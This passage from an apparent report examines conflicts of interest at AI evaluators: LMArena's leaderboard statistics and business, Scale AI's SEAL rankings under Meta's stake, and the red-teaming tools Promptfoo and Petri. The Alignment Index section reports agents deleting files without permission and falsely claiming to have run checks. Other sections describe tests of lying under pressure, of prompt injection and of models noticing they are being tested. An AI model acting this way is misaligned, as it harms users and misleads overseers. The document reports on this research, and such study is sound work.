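The operators first defended themselves on the social network X by saying that they publish only the score of the model a company releases, so a company can't simply report its highest score. This disappointed Willison, because a company can see the scores before it decides which model to release.

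Suppose a company enters several equally good versions of a model, releases the one that scores highest, and keeps that score. Each version's score is the true score plus an error that comes from the limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the highest of 2 scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true score. The highest of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above, and the highest of 27 is about 2.0.

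Arena treats a rating as stable only after at least 1,000 votes. With 1,000 votes and evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a model's win rate is √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 points of score, so the standard error of the score is about 11 points.

| Votes per version | Standard error of each score | Best of 10 is too high by | Best of 27 is too high by |
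|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 17 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 10 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 5 points | 7 points |

LMArena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The arithmetic above gives 14 for that case, so LMArena's figure is believable. Singh and colleagues found much larger gains by simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They report about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena correctly objected that such results depend on the assumed variation between versions. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, several times what voting error alone would produce.

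Real versions do differ in quality, though, so picking the highest score selects for both quality and luck. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 27 points, and voting error adds a standard deviation of 11 points. The winner's published score will be about 58 points above the average version's, with about 50 points due to quality and 8 to luck. The operators' claim that any sizeable boost must come from a better model is then mostly correct, provided that "better" means better liked by visitors to this website. A rival that entered a single version, chosen without such a test, would still miss the 50-point gain in quality. If it did not know that it could have entered more versions, it has a fair complaint even though nobody's score is badly wrong.

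The Cohere team also tried this on the live site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference is statistical noise because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, and margins of that size should produce an average gap of about 12 points between identical copies. But a company allowed to publish only the higher score can gain places in the ranking from noise alone, four in this case. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

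New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck on a score. If 1,000 votes from before release overstate a score by 22 points, the pooled score is still about 7 points too high after 2,000 fresh votes and about 2 points too high after 9,000. The operators promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. By September 2025, the LMArena policy was broader, applying a "preliminary" mark to every released model that had been tested anonymously, but it no longer specified how many votes would remove the mark.

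Throwing away the earlier votes would remove the bias at once, and Arena can do this. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 it recalculated several scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 using only votes from 1 July onwards, though it gave no reason.

Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withdrawing scores, so that every version's result would stay public, and for a cap on private versions, such as three at a time. Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither. Companies may test as many versions as the system can handle, receive the results privately and withdraw a version partway through. Developers understandably want to keep unreleased products private, but they have little reason to hide how many versions they tried. If Arena printed that number beside each score, readers could make the correction in the table themselves.

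### Who gets the votes

Each match gives the developers involved a prompt from a real user. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, based on the number of matches each company's models appeared in. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models, saying that its own statistics showed 40.9% and that the lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so the dispute is mostly about which models to call open.

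Developers receive unequal shares of the data for several reasons, some of which they control. When Cohere entered three versions instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the site sends it, while one whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask the operators for at most a fifth of the data.

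Other reasons are under the operators' control, above all how often the site shows each model. In the matches the team collected, the most frequently shown models from OpenAI and Google each reached 34% of a day's matches, compared with 22% for xAI and 3.3% for the small company Reka. Each figure is the maximum across all of a company's models and all days in a fairly small, noisy sample, so the figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The operators didn't deny the contrast, and said they show the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors enjoy the site more that way.

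That approach suits a website but is poor experimental design. The organisers had proposed in an earlier paper to choose the pairs of models whose comparison was most uncertain, but Singh and colleagues saw no sign that they had done so. The rule has since moved closer to what the critics wanted. In September 2025, a model's chance of appearing rose with its score and with the uncertainty of that score. By April 2026, the chance was "typically uniform", with extra showings for new and leading models. The October 2026 version no longer mentions that exception, though it still allows adjustments for "overall user experience".

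The operators also decide when to remove a model from matches. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in matches, while the official list of retired models included 47. The removal rate was modestly higher for open models (88–89%) than for proprietary ones (80%). Removal affects the ranking because the prompts change over time. For example, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that is good at Russian but was removed in 2023 would miss the wins it would get now. In a simulation with four models and a shift from one kind of task to another, removing one model halfway through changed the final order of all four.

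Since June 2025 the operators have kept a public list of retired models, which settles the complaint about silent removal. They also reweight the votes so that a model doesn't gain just by appearing more often. Reweighting can correct for too few matches, but it can't replace the results of matches a retired model never played.

### What the votes are worth to a developer

The most quoted number in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is a 112% gain from training on Arena data. The team trained three copies of a Cohere base model with about 7 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their mix of training examples, of which Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70%. The team then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

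| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Because no humans voted, LMArena rejected the number as evidence about its own ranking. The critics reply that the operators published ArenaHard themselves, and that its rankings correlate at 98.6% with those from human votes. But that correlation comes from models that had not trained specifically for this sort of prompt, and it may be weaker for models that had. The size of any gain on the live ranking remained unknown.

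Some gain on the live ranking was still likely, because some prompts recur. Of the December 2024 prompts that the site sent to Cohere, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025.

Arena's operators later supplied better evidence than their critics had that Arena's votes can help a model climb its rankings. In October 2026 Arena reported that it had used 5 million of its own votes to train image generators, combining them with rewards for meeting written criteria. One of the models, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live image ranking. This result is for images rather than text, and the written criteria may account for part of the rise, but it is now hard to maintain that the votes are of little use for this purpose.

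### From a university project to a $3.1 billion company

Even the Berkeley project took industry money. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Google's data science platform Kaggle and the cloud company Together among its early donors. In April 2025 the organisers turned the project into a company and promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". LMArena admitted at the time that they had not settled on a business model, but said they knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations to speed up development.

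Less than two months after the company's founding became public, PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) reported a $600 million valuation, citing unnamed sources. The company launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025, after this funding round. Figures for the next two rounds come from a press release by LMArena (2026) and from UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

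| Funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Annual revenue at the current pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million (reported) | No paid product yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million (December 2025) |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | $100 million (June 2026) |

The revenue figures are run rates, which project a recent period's sales over a whole year, so Arena may not have earned $100 million in any twelve-month period. In the January release, the company said it works with labs and enterprises including OpenAI, Google and xAI, and that they all use its evaluations to improve their models.

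### What separates the paid work from the ranking

This revenue is not evidence that Arena biases its ranking. Evaluation is nearly its whole business, so a scandal would badly damage the company.

The paid service could affect the ranking even if nobody tampers with the votes. According to LMArena's *New Product*, customers get in-depth evaluations based on feedback from the site's visitors, samples of that feedback and guaranteed delivery dates. Votes from the same community decide the public ranking, so if the service works as advertised, a customer should learn what those visitors like, and its next model should rank higher. The American rule against auditors advising the companies they audit is meant to prevent much the same problem.

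Arena's safeguards are mostly promises about method. It promises to evaluate every public model in the same way "regardless of any commercial interest", to keep the leaderboard free, and to offer flexible prices to nonprofits and open-weight developers. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the result. This rule is valuable because it prevents a customer from hiding a bad score for a model already on sale.

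The launch page, the current policy and the FAQ describe no separate staff for paid and public work, no barrier between the two sets of data, no outside auditor and no rule on conflicts of interest. The policy also doesn't require the leaderboard to mark which developers are customers. Arena may have such arrangements internally, but readers of these pages can't rely on them.

Outsiders can check part of Arena's work. Arena has published the software that computes the rankings, and its changelog lists changes of method with their dates and often the reasons. To its credit, in May 2026 Arena corrected a bias that would have favoured the companies whose models people already used most, and it explained how. It had begun turning some ordinary one-model chats into matches between two models, and it noticed that a model did better if the same company had made the model used earlier in the chat.

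The mid-2025 policy committed Chatbot Arena to releasing all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, so that anyone could reproduce it. Later versions mention only "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". Even releasing every public vote would not expose the private tests, where a favour to a customer would be hardest to see.

Arena also promotes its own product, Max, a router introduced in February 2026 that sends each prompt to whichever model should handle it best. Max was trained on more than 5 million Arena votes. In October Arena advertised that the newest version matches the leading models in Agent Arena, its ranking of AI agents, at 37% lower cost. The policy reserves the leaderboard for foundation models from their own developers, which seems to keep Max off the official list. But Arena wrote and runs the test it uses to sell Max, and it decides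 which competitors' models Max sends work to. There is no sign of foul play, but this gives Arena a more direct interest in the results than a customer's fee does, and the published policy doesn't address it.

Competition might keep Arena careful. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes a rival ranking, but its owner, Scale, supplies AI developers with training data.

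### Ranking agents on alignment

Arena launched the Alignment Index on 8 October 2026, the day it announced its latest funding. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people used AI agents for their own tasks. It looks for failures such as unauthorised actions, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and "deceptive completion", where an agent claims to have finished a task it has not. Arena listed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers, and reported that even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run. UA.News describes an early ranking in which several OpenAI models led, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

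Real sessions have a clear advantage over laboratory tests because a model helping someone tidy a folder has fewer signs that it is being tested. According to IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*, a Chinese news report, Arena argued in its funding announcement that fixed tests stop working once a model detects them, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in actual use.

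There are enough sessions to measure common failures, but not rare ones. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A failure that occurs in 1% of sessions would show up about 33 times, and chance alone could move the measured rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.3%. Two models with true rates of 1% and 1.2% could easily be ranked in the wrong order. A safety ranking would ideally catch disasters that happen once in 10,000 sessions, but a given model's sessions would most likely not include one.

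Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. Visitors can say which answer they prefer, but detecting a false claim to have run a check requires reading the record of the session. Arena already uses a language model similarly in Agent Arena, to judge whether a failed command was the agent's fault. If a language model also grades the Alignment Index, it matters who made that model. A week before the launch, Arena published research in which AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than humans did.

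Arena also keeps changing its definitions. It changed how it scores agents' response to correction on 30 September and how it scores their use of the command line on 12 October, and the second change shifted many models. It updated its Agent Arena definitions again on 18 November. Its stated reasons for the first two changes are good. For example, the old rules gave no credit to an agent that made no mistakes to begin with. Arena also explained both changes publicly, so that "the community and our customers" would understand them. But with each revision Arena decides whose models move up, and some of those developers pay it. An outsider who wanted to test a revision would need the sessions, which contain people's files and unfinished work, so Arena could not publish them as freely as it can publish votes.

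## Scale AI, a data supplier and examiner partly owned by Meta

Scale AI pays people to write and grade examples that AI models learn from, and sells the results to AI developers. Since May 2024 it has also ranked those developers' models on private tests. In June 2025 Meta, which buys data from Scale and competes in its rankings, acquired 49% of the company. Unlike Arena, which sells testing to the companies on its leaderboard, Scale also sells the companies it ranks some of their training data, so it may know a good deal about a model before anyone ranks it.

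### Selling data and ranking models

According to Verdict's summary of a Reuters report, Scale's revenue in 2024 was $870 million, of which Google paid $150 million. Scale's contractors include historians and scientists with advanced degrees, and one piece of their work can cost a developer $100. Developers train models to imitate the answers these experts write, or to produce the kind of answer the experts prefer.

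Scale's Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab (SEAL) produces the rankings. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) introduced the first of them, which covered coding, mathematics, following instructions and working in several languages. Scale funded the tests, hired experts to write the prompts, and said that private datasets like these "can't be gamed".

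Testing a model can reveal the prompts to its developer, so Scale decided that a model could normally enter a ranking only the first time its developer encountered the prompts. It allowed exceptions for major launches and would show those entries in grey with a warning. It also planned to have trusted outside organisations review its work.

The rule covers developers who learn the prompts by being tested, but not those who buy training examples from the company that wrote the test, perhaps written by the same contractors. This is common, since Scale AI's *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions* claims that 90% of the world's leading builders of generative AI use the company's services.

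### What a supplier learns about its customers

A developer that orders several thousand worked problems in tax law is probably trying to make its next model better at tax law. If it asks contractors to choose between two answers from an unreleased model, the supplier can see what the model writes and where it fails. The instructions to contractors may reveal more, because they explain which answers the developer wants and which requests its model should refuse. An order for examples of dangerous requests can show which ones the model still answers.

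Sacra's investment research piece *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* says customers give Scale unreleased model outputs, safety data, grading criteria and product roadmaps. Contractors need to see a model's answers to grade them, but a careful customer can withhold its roadmap.

This information would be useful to a competitor, and also to an examiner that wanted to favour a customer, because the examiner would know what the customer's model had practised.

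### An experiment with two simulated suppliers

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, argued that a company shouldn't both supply training data and rank the models trained on it. They pointed out that Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. Such a supplier has a financial reason to design tests that suit its customers. Even an honest one may write test prompts that resemble its training prompts, or ask the same people to do both jobs, and those people may prefer answers that sound like their own. (Maini also works at DatologyAI, another company in the training-data business.)

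Bansal and Maini tested the last of these mechanisms on models from 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the two suppliers because the models had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena. Each supplier answered the same 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini then trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers (model A) and another on Claude's (model B). Both copies answered 805 new queries, and both suppliers judged which answer to each query was better.

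| Judge | Preferred model A, trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred model B, trained on Claude's answers | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 | 1,003 | 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 | 489 | 959 | 1,040 |

Model A leads by 7 points when GPT-4o is the judge and trails by 81 when Claude is. Companies publicly celebrate leads of 5 to 20 points on Chatbot Arena, so a bias of this size could matter commercially.

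Bansal and Maini also calculate a "self-bias" for each judge. They take the number of times the judge preferred its own pupil, subtract the number of times the other judge did, and divide by the sum of the two:

GPT-4o: (407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 93/721 ≈ 12.9%

Claude: (489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 93/885 ≈ 10.5%

They suggest that these figures may differ because the judges do, but that can't be the reason. Each judge gave 803 verdicts, and every verdict for one model is a verdict against the other, so the two numerators have to be equal. The percentages differ only because model B won more verdicts overall.

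The experiment does establish that the judges disagree. GPT-4o preferred model A 50.7% of the time and Claude preferred it 39.1% of the time, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is about 2.5 points, so chance is a poor explanation. But suppose an impartial judge would prefer model A in q% of cases. GPT-4o's bias towards its own pupil is then 50.7 − q, Claude's is q − 39.1, and

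(50.7 − q) + (q − 39.1) = 11.6

whatever the value of q. If the two models are about equally good, Claude is responsible for nearly all of the gap. If model B really is better about 61% of the time, Claude is impartial and GPT-4o is the biased judge. Splitting the gap would take a judge that had trained neither model.

The experiment also used two language models in place of a human workforce like Scale's. GPT-4o wrote all 10,000 of its answers in much the same style, and Bansal and Maini cite earlier evidence that language models recognise and favour their own text. Thousands of contractors write in many styles, although shared guidelines make their writing more alike. A commercial model also learns from several suppliers and much other text. The effect at a real supplier is therefore probably smaller than 11.6 points, unless the supplier also lets test material into its training data, which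 the experiment deliberately excluded. Bansal and Maini say they did not see the effect in SEAL's rankings at the time.

In September 2025, Scale launched SEAL Showdown, a ranking that comes closer to what worried them. It relies on votes from Scale's contributors in more than 100 countries. Bloomberg reports that they vote without pay and get free use of expensive models in return. Any contributors who also write training data may be voting on models that learned from their work.

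### Meta's investment

Meta paid $14.3 billion for its 49% non-voting stake in Scale. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that the deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion, about double its previous valuation. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's new "superintelligence" effort and took a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees with him. He kept his seat on Scale's board, according to Fortune (2025). Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

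Within a week Scale tried to reassure its customers. Lennon (Scale's general counsel) and Levinson promised in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (2025) that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or customers' confidential information, and that Scale kept each customer's data separate. They also said that Wang, like any outside director, would stay out of daily management, and that Scale's conflict-of-interest rules provided for recusal. Droege said in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had been a customer since 2019 and would get "no preferential access".

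Google, then Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend $200 million with the company in 2025. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Google now planned to leave and was already talking to Scale's competitors. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were reportedly also considering leaving.

OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence of alarm. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, first said that the company would keep working with Scale. Days later OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing the work out, but a spokesperson said this had begun before the Meta deal because OpenAI needed more specialised data than Scale could provide (Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). The spokesperson added that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. Metz notes that Forbes had earlier reported a gradual withdrawal, which supports this account.

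Nobody has publicly shown that Scale passed a customer's secrets to Meta. Such a leak could be hard to detect, because Meta could act on a hint about a rival's priorities without copying any files. Still, the public evidence shows only that Meta has a possible route to its rivals' information through Scale, and that some of those rivals thought the risk serious enough to leave Scale.

### What non-voting shares and internal barriers prevent

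Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so Meta can't use them to elect directors or outvote the other owners. But Scale still has reasons to please Meta, which has a claim on nearly half of Scale's value and is a customer Scale wants to keep.

Meta also has a senior executive on Scale's board. Scale AI (2026) described Wang as chairman in July 2026, when it announced that the board had appointed Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as chief executive. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a Chinese news item from December, lists him as both chairman of Scale and chief AI officer of Meta. The board he chairs appoints the chief executive, who is ultimately responsible for SEAL. Wang may well stand aside from some decisions, but it is hard to see him as an ordinary outside director.

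An internal information barrier uses rules and access controls to keep one group of staff from seeing another group's data. It works best on files, since a company can limit who opens them and record who did. It can't remove what people already know, and Wang had run Scale while it worked for Google and OpenAI. Recusal has a similar weakness, because someone has to spot the conflict before the discussion starts, and almost anything about Scale's other AI customers could be a conflict for a Meta executive.

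In 2025, Scale promised a barrier between itself and Meta to protect customers' secrets. To protect the SEAL rankings, Scale would also need to separate the staff who sell training data from the staff who run SEAL. Bansal and Maini proposed this, along with a public statement of each evaluator's financial interests. Neither SEAL's launch announcement nor its current leaderboard page describes such a separation.

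Even a perfect barrier to sharing confidential information would not stop Scale from testing models on subjects that favor Meta, because published scores already show what Meta's models are good at.

### Why customers have more power than readers

A customer that distrusts Scale can switch to another company without proof, so Scale can suffer the loss L in the inequality G > p × L before anyone detects misuse.

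Scale soon felt the effects, and in July 2025 it cut 200 jobs, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. According to Mako's *מטא השקיעה בה מיליארדים*, an Israeli news report, Droege blamed overhiring and changes in demand, and told staff he hoped to win back customers who had slowed their work. Mint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports more cuts in 2026, this time among staff who serve the leading AI companies. Scale has meanwhile sold more to governments and to large organisations such as the Mayo Clinic, and Forbes expects its 2026 revenue to pass $1 billion.

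People who read the leaderboards have no such power. They pay nothing, so they have no business to withdraw, and no contract lets them inspect the private prompts. Some may not know that they depend on Scale. Epoch AI, for example, takes its figures for EnigmaEval, a test of difficult puzzles, from Scale's public leaderboard. If Scale's scores were wrong by mistake or skewed to favour someone, Epoch's readers would see those scores too.

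The customers who left Scale did so to protect their own secrets, but their departure may have made its rankings less independent. When Google leaves, Meta accounts for a larger share of Scale's remaining business, so Scale has more to lose by displeasing Meta. New business from hospitals and governments has the opposite effect, because those customers gain nothing if Meta's models rank first.

### Meta's models in the 2026 rankings

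Scale now publishes its rankings on a website called Scale Labs, whose leaderboard page showed 19 of them in October 2026. Meta's and Anthropic's models each led at least five, OpenAI's at least four and Google's at least three. Meta's models took the top three places in three of the rankings, which covered finance, law and support for people in crisis.

Some outside evidence makes those results plausible. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta's first Muse Spark model beat its rivals on HealthBench Hard, a health test that OpenAI created. Meta also admitted at the time that it was behind on coding, and none of its models leads any of Scale's five software-engineering rankings.

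The page repeats the rule that a model can enter only when its developer first encounters the prompts. Scale can hardly be applying it strictly, since several rankings include successive models from the same developer. This may be partly because some of the prompts are now public. The leniency benefits Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Meta. The page does not mention Meta's stake or name the outside reviewers that Scale planned in 2024. Epoch, by contrast, now discloses OpenAI's role alongside the FrontierMath scores.

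The crisis-support ranking is a safety test. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) describes 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and revised AI-drafted lists of what a good reply should contain. A model's score is the weighted share of those criteria that its replies meet. Among 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 88.4%, followed by two more Meta models with 84.9% and 80.6%. The median was 71.4%.

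Three language models decide whether a reply meets each criterion. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, is Meta's, and it is the most lenient of the three. Rein and colleagues recognised that this looked suspicious and tested for bias. Removing the Meta judge lowered Muse Spark 1.2's score by 6.9 points, less than the average drop of 7.6 points for models unrelated to any of the judges. A different panel with no Meta model put the same five models at the top in the same order. Llama 4 Maverick also ranked itself last. This is good evidence that the judges did not favour Meta.

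Length is a more serious problem. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply has 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. After a statistical adjustment for length, Muse Spark 1.2 falls from first place to seventh. Rein and colleagues think the adjustment may overcorrect, because including a crisis number or a safety plan also makes a reply longer.

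Their checks on the judges can't detect the overlap that Bansal and Maini described, in which a supplier's training data teaches a model to meet the supplier's own criteria. The results on one group of criteria would be worth examining for this overlap. These criteria usually require the chatbot to say that it is not a clinician or a substitute for professional care. Of the 25 models, 22 meet between 5% and 11% of them, but the best model, which is Meta's, meets 85%. Meta may just have decided that its chatbot should give such warnings, and removing these criteria leaves the order of the models unchanged. There is no evidence that Scale sold Meta training data based on similar criteria. Scale could help settle the question by stating whether it also used the test's contributors or guidelines in its work for Meta. Rein and colleagues discuss the risk of favouring "a Meta model" without mentioning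 there that Meta owns 49% of their employer.

Scale is releasing half of the conversations, with the criteria and every judge's verdicts, so outsiders can recompute the results for that half. It is keeping the other 359 conversations private. Judging by the published margins of error, a gap of about 2 points between a model's scores on the two halves would be unlikely to be due to chance, which makes this a much more sensitive check than FrontierMath's 50 withheld problems. Comparing the scores could expose a developer that trained on the public half, but not one that had obtained both halves.

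### Tests shared with the Center for AI Safety

Scale built some of its best-known tests with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. One of them, MASK, measures whether a model will lie under pressure. It first uses neutral questions to establish what the model believes, then gives the model a reason to say otherwise. Scale AI's *MASK* ranks models on 500 private examples. The score is the share of cases in which a model does not lie, so evasive answers count in its favour.

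This ranking shows no sign of favouring Meta. When Scale last updated it in September 2025, three months after the investment, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked 42nd with a score of about 50%, compared with 96% for the leader. The public and private examples came from the same pools of annotators, which makes the two sets comparable, but Scale doesn't say whether those annotators also write training data for its customers.

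The partners' other well-known test, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 public questions at the edge of academic knowledge and measures ability, not safety. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and Scale recruited reviewers from Outlier, its own platform for contributors. The partners also hold a private set of questions, meant to show whether developers have trained on the public ones. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports no scores on the private set, so readers cannot compare results on the two sets. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released an updated exam that replaced some of the easy questions with harder ones from the private set.

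Wang is among the Scale staff credited with the exam. He could have received that credit without reading any of the questions, and nothing suggests that he passed any to Meta. But Scale asks readers to trust a private question set, so it could reasonably publish a list of everyone who has had access to it, particularly since its chairman runs AI development at one of the companies being tested.

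## Two testing tools, one bought by an AI company and one given away

Promptfoo and Petri are free, open-source programs that look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour in AI systems. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy the company that makes Promptfoo. In May Anthropic, which had built Petri, handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops tools for testing AI. Anyone can read the code of both programs, unlike the private prompts that Scale uses to rank models, so the programs are harder to rig unnoticed. Whoever runs them still controls much more than the code.

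### Attacking an application and questioning a model

A company that has built a customer-service chatbot can use Promptfoo to attack it before criminals do. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Promptfoo uses AI models to talk to the chatbot as hostile customers would. When an attack works, Promptfoo records it, analyses why it succeeded and tries a stronger version. It looks for leaks of private data and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. It also catches more ordinary failures, such as a chatbot promising customers something the company can't deliver. Developers can run the same tests on several companies' models and compare the results.

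Petri tests the model rather than the application. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, and an AI model called the auditor turns it into a conversation with the model being tested, called the target. The auditor plays the user, invents the documents and tools that the scenario needs, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on behaviours such as deception and flattery. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* offers more than 170 ready-made scenarios and 38 scales for the judge.

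When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it published results for 14 models on 111 scenarios. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, while its older Claude Opus 3 was among the worst for flattery. Anthropic called the exercise "very provisional" and warned that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. Anyone could inspect the scenarios and run them again, but Anthropic had chosen them.

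### How many people use Promptfoo

Published counts of Promptfoo's users differ by a factor of almost three.

| Date and source | Developers | Companies in the Fortune 500 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Promptfoo | More than 125,000 | More than 30 |
| March 2026, Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* | More than 350,000 in total, 130,000 active each month | More than 25% |
| March 2026, Futurum's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* | More than 150,000 | More than 25% |

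Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo, so the lowest and highest counts of developers both come from people with something to sell, and Futurum, an analyst firm, doesn't seem to have counted independently. The figures may all have been reported honestly. A quarter of the Fortune 500 is 125 companies, about four times the earlier figure of 30, but The Next Web explains that those 30 were running Promptfoo's enterprise platform in production. The later figure covers any company where a team relies on the tool. The number of monthly users is the best guide to how many people a change at Promptfoo would affect now, and 130,000 is a lot for a company with 23 staff.

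Those users include OpenAI's competitors. Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among them.

### What OpenAI bought and what it promised

OpenAI did not disclose the price it paid for Promptfoo, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Investors had valued the company at $86 million the previous July. By April, Promptfoo's code page described it as part of OpenAI.

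OpenAI bought Promptfoo mainly for Frontier, a platform on which companies build and run AI agents that OpenAI calls "coworkers" (OpenAI, 2026). Frontier will include Promptfoo's attacks as a built-in feature, along with reports that help customers document their testing for compliance. Built-in testing is convenient, and agents with access to a company's databases need testing, but customers who rely on these reports will be using OpenAI's software to assess OpenAI's agents.

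OpenAI promised to continue building Promptfoo's open-source project. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, also promised that it would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". OpenAI's competitors and their customers need that second promise more, but it does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The founders now work for OpenAI, which could overrule them.

Competitors could also cut off a rival's tool from their models. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, saying it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). Promptfoo would be harder to cut off because its users connect to each model with their own accounts. Anthropic or Google would have to forbid customers to use the tool, rather than end one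 contract.

### What Anthropic handed over

Anthropic said it transferred Petri to make the tool independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. It compared the move with its earlier donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

Meridian moved the code into its own repository, publishes new versions under the Petri name, and decides what goes into them. It describes Petri as a collaboration, based on Anthropic's work, with the red team of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is also a major user of Petri, which is a large part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research.

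Anthropic's announcement covers the handover of development but gives no terms for money, staff or board seats, and doesn't state who owns the name. Meridian's introduction to Petri doesn't list any funders or directors. Meridian may be fully independent of Anthropic, but to confirm this, a user needs to know who pays for the work and who can dismiss the people doing it. Both organisations had good reason to publish this information with the transfer, since its stated purpose was credibility. After its own problems with disclosure, Epoch now names its larger donors.

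Anthropic still contributes research. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, which introduced a way to test models inside the software they run in when deployed, was a joint project with AISI, Anthropic and two other groups, including Meridian Cambridge (a different organization from Meridian Labs). Meridian Labs now offers the method as an add-on called Dish. Accepting ideas from Anthropic is sensible, since few people know more about testing models, and it gives Anthropic no power to block anything.

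### Claude as the judge

Anthropic's most visible remaining influence is through its models. Users can choose any model for each of Petri's three roles, but Meridian's worked examples use Claude as both auditor and judge. In one example in Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, Claude Opus 4.6 judges three models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, including itself.

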